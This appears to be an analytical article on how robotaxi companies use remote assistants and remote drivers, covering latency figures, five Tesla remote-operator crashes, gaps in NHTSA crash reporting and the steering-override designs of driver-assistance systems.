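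Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer at most one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, because agents take breaks and some of them deal with collisions and towing, but this limit is too high to rule out much.

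The table combines the letters with the delays that the companies gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. His office published the delays in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
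| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo says it avoids remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. Markey's staff object that the company's overseas agents have two-thirds more delay than its American agents. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, though they accept that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

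The extra tenth of a second probably matters little. A car at 25 mph travels about a metre in that time, compared with 56 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to read the scene and reply. Advice is therefore always somewhat out of date, wherever the agent sits, and safety depends on whether the car checks the advice against its own sensors before acting. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles do this.

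The US National Transportation Safety Board examined a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car can reject a remote assistant's suggested path when its sensors show a cyclist in the way. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a sign or signal means, because its own uncertainty about the meaning may be why it asked.

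This bears on who counts as the driver. The safety engineer Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone can become a driver by supplying a single input, even without an accelerator to press. He suggests that a Waymo car might reasonably count as a level 2 system, one that a person must supervise, during the few tens of seconds when it seeks help. Waymo answers that its software performs the whole driving task throughout. That fairly describes steering and collision avoidance, and the agent does not supervise the manoeuvre as a level 2 driver would. But at the school bus, the important decision was whether to pass, and the car relied on what a person had told it.

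Half of Waymo's agents hold Philippine rather than American driving licences, which Markey's staff consider a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to a team based entirely in the United States. When agents advise on traffic law, their knowledge of the local rules is probably a bigger concern than their distance from the car.

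### Driving the car from a distance

Tesla's remote staff can talk to passengers, change a waypoint, reboot a system or move the car a short way forwards or backwards. If none of this works, they may take over the driving. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits their speed to 10 mph. The software also checks the connection and the condition of the vehicle before it accepts commands.

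Tesla's reason for using remote drivers is that they can move a badly placed car immediately, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Waymo has prepared for a narrower version of the same problem. If a car stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey in February that nobody had used this tool outside training. A mistake at 2 mph can do much less harm than one at 10 mph, because a car at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy and moves 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, instead of 27 centimetres.

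Refusing to drive remotely can also leave vehicles stranded. When Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem with advice, the vehicle stays where it stopped, and the company may send someone to it. A stranded car is a hazard on a motorway, though only a nuisance in a car park. A regulator choosing between the two policies would want to know how long cars are stranded, where they stop, and how often remote drivers hit something. The letters do not give waiting times, and the evidence on collisions comes from crash reports.

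### Five crashes under remote driving

By September 2026 Tesla had reported five collisions that happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* covers the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* adds the two from August.

| Date and city | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
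| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward; the operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation; the operator hit a temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The operator was recovering the car from a dead-end road, went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
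| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV; it hit the SUV as the operator moved it forward | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving through an alley between a utility pole and a rubbish skip, and hit the skip | 1 mph |

The last three crashes caused only property damage. The first two involved no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, though a safety monitor was on board each time.

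Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED (*Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*) that the first two crashes raised questions about how much the operators could see, how sharply, and with how much delay. The later crashes suggest a problem with what the operators could see more than with delay. At 0.4 mph a car moves 9 centimetres in half a second, so even with a slow connection the Dallas operator would have had time to stop if the video showed how narrow the gap was. A camera can also miss a stump in the grass that someone standing beside the car would notice.

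The collisions with the fence and the barricade both happened below 10 mph, so the speed cap that Tesla described to Markey would not have prevented either. The three later collisions were much slower, which may mean that operators have become more careful, but five crashes are too few to tell.

Tesla withheld the written narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential until May 2026, ten months after the car hit the fence. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, points out that in two of the five reports Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field meant for it. Those two crashes were the fastest of the five, and a search of that field alone would miss them.

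### The missing denominator

Crash reports include remote interventions only when there has been a crash. Electrek correctly notes that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, but this would be true however safe remote driving was. If an operator freed a thousand cars without damage and hit a fence with the next one, the federal database would include only the intervention that ended in a collision.

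NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires these reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Companies must report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but they do not have to report how often people take over. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so it does not adjust the crash counts for exposure. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff intervene, and all of them declined to say. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing.

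Mileage and crash counts alone are not enough to calculate how often a takeover ends in a crash. The number of remote-driving crashes per mile is the number of takeovers per mile multiplied by the chance that a takeover ends in a crash, so rare, risky takeovers can produce the same crash rate as frequent, safer ones. Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors on 22 January 2026. By Motorhead's count, Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly two million miles from then to the end of September. The table shows what those three crashes would mean under different assumptions.

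| If operators took over once every | Takeovers in two million miles | Share ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 miles | 200 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 miles | 20 | 15% |

The public record is consistent with both the first case, in which remote driving would be a fairly dependable way to free a stuck car, and the last, in which it would be alarming.

The comparison with other companies has the same weakness. Motorhead found no description of remote driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. This supports the companies' account that their staff do not drive the cars remotely, but it does not show that remote advice is safer than remote driving. The order covers only crashes, so it leaves out the clearest known failure of remote advice, which is illegally passing a school bus without hitting anything.

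The 30-second rule could also leave out some remote driving. If an operator switched the automation off, drove a car along an alley for a minute and then hit a wall, the company would not have to report the crash on a literal reading of the rule. Tesla does not appear to have relied on this gap, since it listed its system as engaged in all five crashes. But that creates a different problem, because "engaged" then includes crashes in which a person was steering.

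Even a published count would need a definition of what was counted. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey contrasts a former Waymo operator's reported account of intervening about 30 times a day with the 21 disengagements that the company reported for more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The senator could not explain the difference, but the operator and the company may have been counting different events. Waymo now separates requests from answers, and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so a company could truthfully report many requests and few interventions for the same week.

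Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around these obstacles. It does not show that remote interactions have become less frequent overall, because the share would also fall if other kinds had increased.

In March, Markey called on NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing a bill to restrict the use of remote operators. His staff had found no federal standards for their work.

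### Private cars that resist, let go or share

In a private car with driver assistance, the person who may need to intervene is already in the driver's seat. The coupling between driver and system varies by make, particularly in what happens when the driver turns the wheel slightly.

NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in April 2024. It found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering by hand, and that the automatic steering switched off if they persisted. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other manufacturers' systems that it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

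A driver may want to move half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room. In a car that resists and then lets go, the driver has to push through the resistance, steer unaided and switch the system back on afterwards. Because such a small correction requires a full takeover of the steering, many drivers will decide that the cyclist already has enough room. If the car instead yields and resumes, the driver overrides it briefly and the system then takes back the steering automatically.

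The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has surveyed owners of cars with both kinds of system. Owners whose systems stayed on while they steered were less likely to say that they would take their hands off the wheel. This fits NHTSA's concern, but the survey relied on drivers' own reports, and owners who like to steer may have chosen cars that let them. It also does not show whether holding the wheel keeps a driver attentive, as Abbink claimed.

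Automatic resumption also has a risk, because the driver has to know when the system has resumed. A driver who wrongly believes that lane centring has resumed is in much the same position as the crew of Aeroflot flight 593, who did not know that their autopilot had stopped controlling the roll.

Drivers can override the automation with the accelerator as well as the steering wheel. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Texas left the road at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a woman inside. Local authorities initially said that the driver-assistance system was engaged at the time. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The driver said that he had switched the system on while changing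 the music and then passed out, but nobody has established why he accelerated.

If his account is right, the car responded to an override that no one intended. A designer could have the software ignore a floored accelerator on a residential street, at least when the driver is not steering and a house is straight ahead. But the software would then sometimes block a driver who was accelerating out of the path of a lorry. Cars have traditionally accelerated whenever the driver pressed the pedal, because designers assumed that anyone pressing it was awake. That assumption is less safe with driver assistance, because the car can carry on safely for a while after the driver has stopped paying attention.

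Federal records are a poor guide to how often crashes happen. Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance only if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies may not learn of a crash unless the owner tells them. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than competitors whose cars don't, and can look worse as a result.

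Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes in which airbags inflated in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The total does not separate crashes in which the automation was steering from those in which the driver had just taken over. The crash narratives might show the difference, but manufacturers can ask to keep them confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redaction limits what the public can learn about three further deaths. In a case like the one in Texas, the redacted text would include the fact that the driver had overridden the system.

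### What a useful record would hold

The most valuable addition would be an entry for every takeover, including the uneventful ones. Each entry would give the reason for the takeover, who asked for it, which functions the person controlled and for how long, and what happened next. Robotaxi companies already have most of this information. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions each week, and Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car. For private cars the entry could be shorter, but it should distinguish a nudge of the wheel from a full disengagement, because the same nudge has different effects in the two kinds of steering system.

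Records of remote advice would also need to show how many suggestions the car accepted, changed or refused, and how many later proved wrong. A low refusal rate could mean that agents give good advice or that the car's check rarely catches bad advice, and only a review of the outcomes can show which.

Crashes are rare, so estimating how often remote takeovers end in one requires records of many takeovers. If a company recorded 300 remote takeovers without a collision, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. It would take about 3,000 without a collision to lower that upper limit to 1 in 1,000. Tesla had fewer than 100 robotaxis in May 2026, according to WIRED, compared with nearly 4,000 for Waymo. Pooled figures from several companies would therefore be informative much sooner than figures from one, provided that the companies all counted the same thing.

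The crash rate for takeovers is not directly comparable to the rate for ordinary automated driving. In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control, so those operators started in places the software had already failed to handle. A fairer comparison would be with similarly stuck cars that nobody drove remotely. That would require records of how long those cars stood there, whether they blocked traffic or an ambulance, and whether anything hit them before help arrived.
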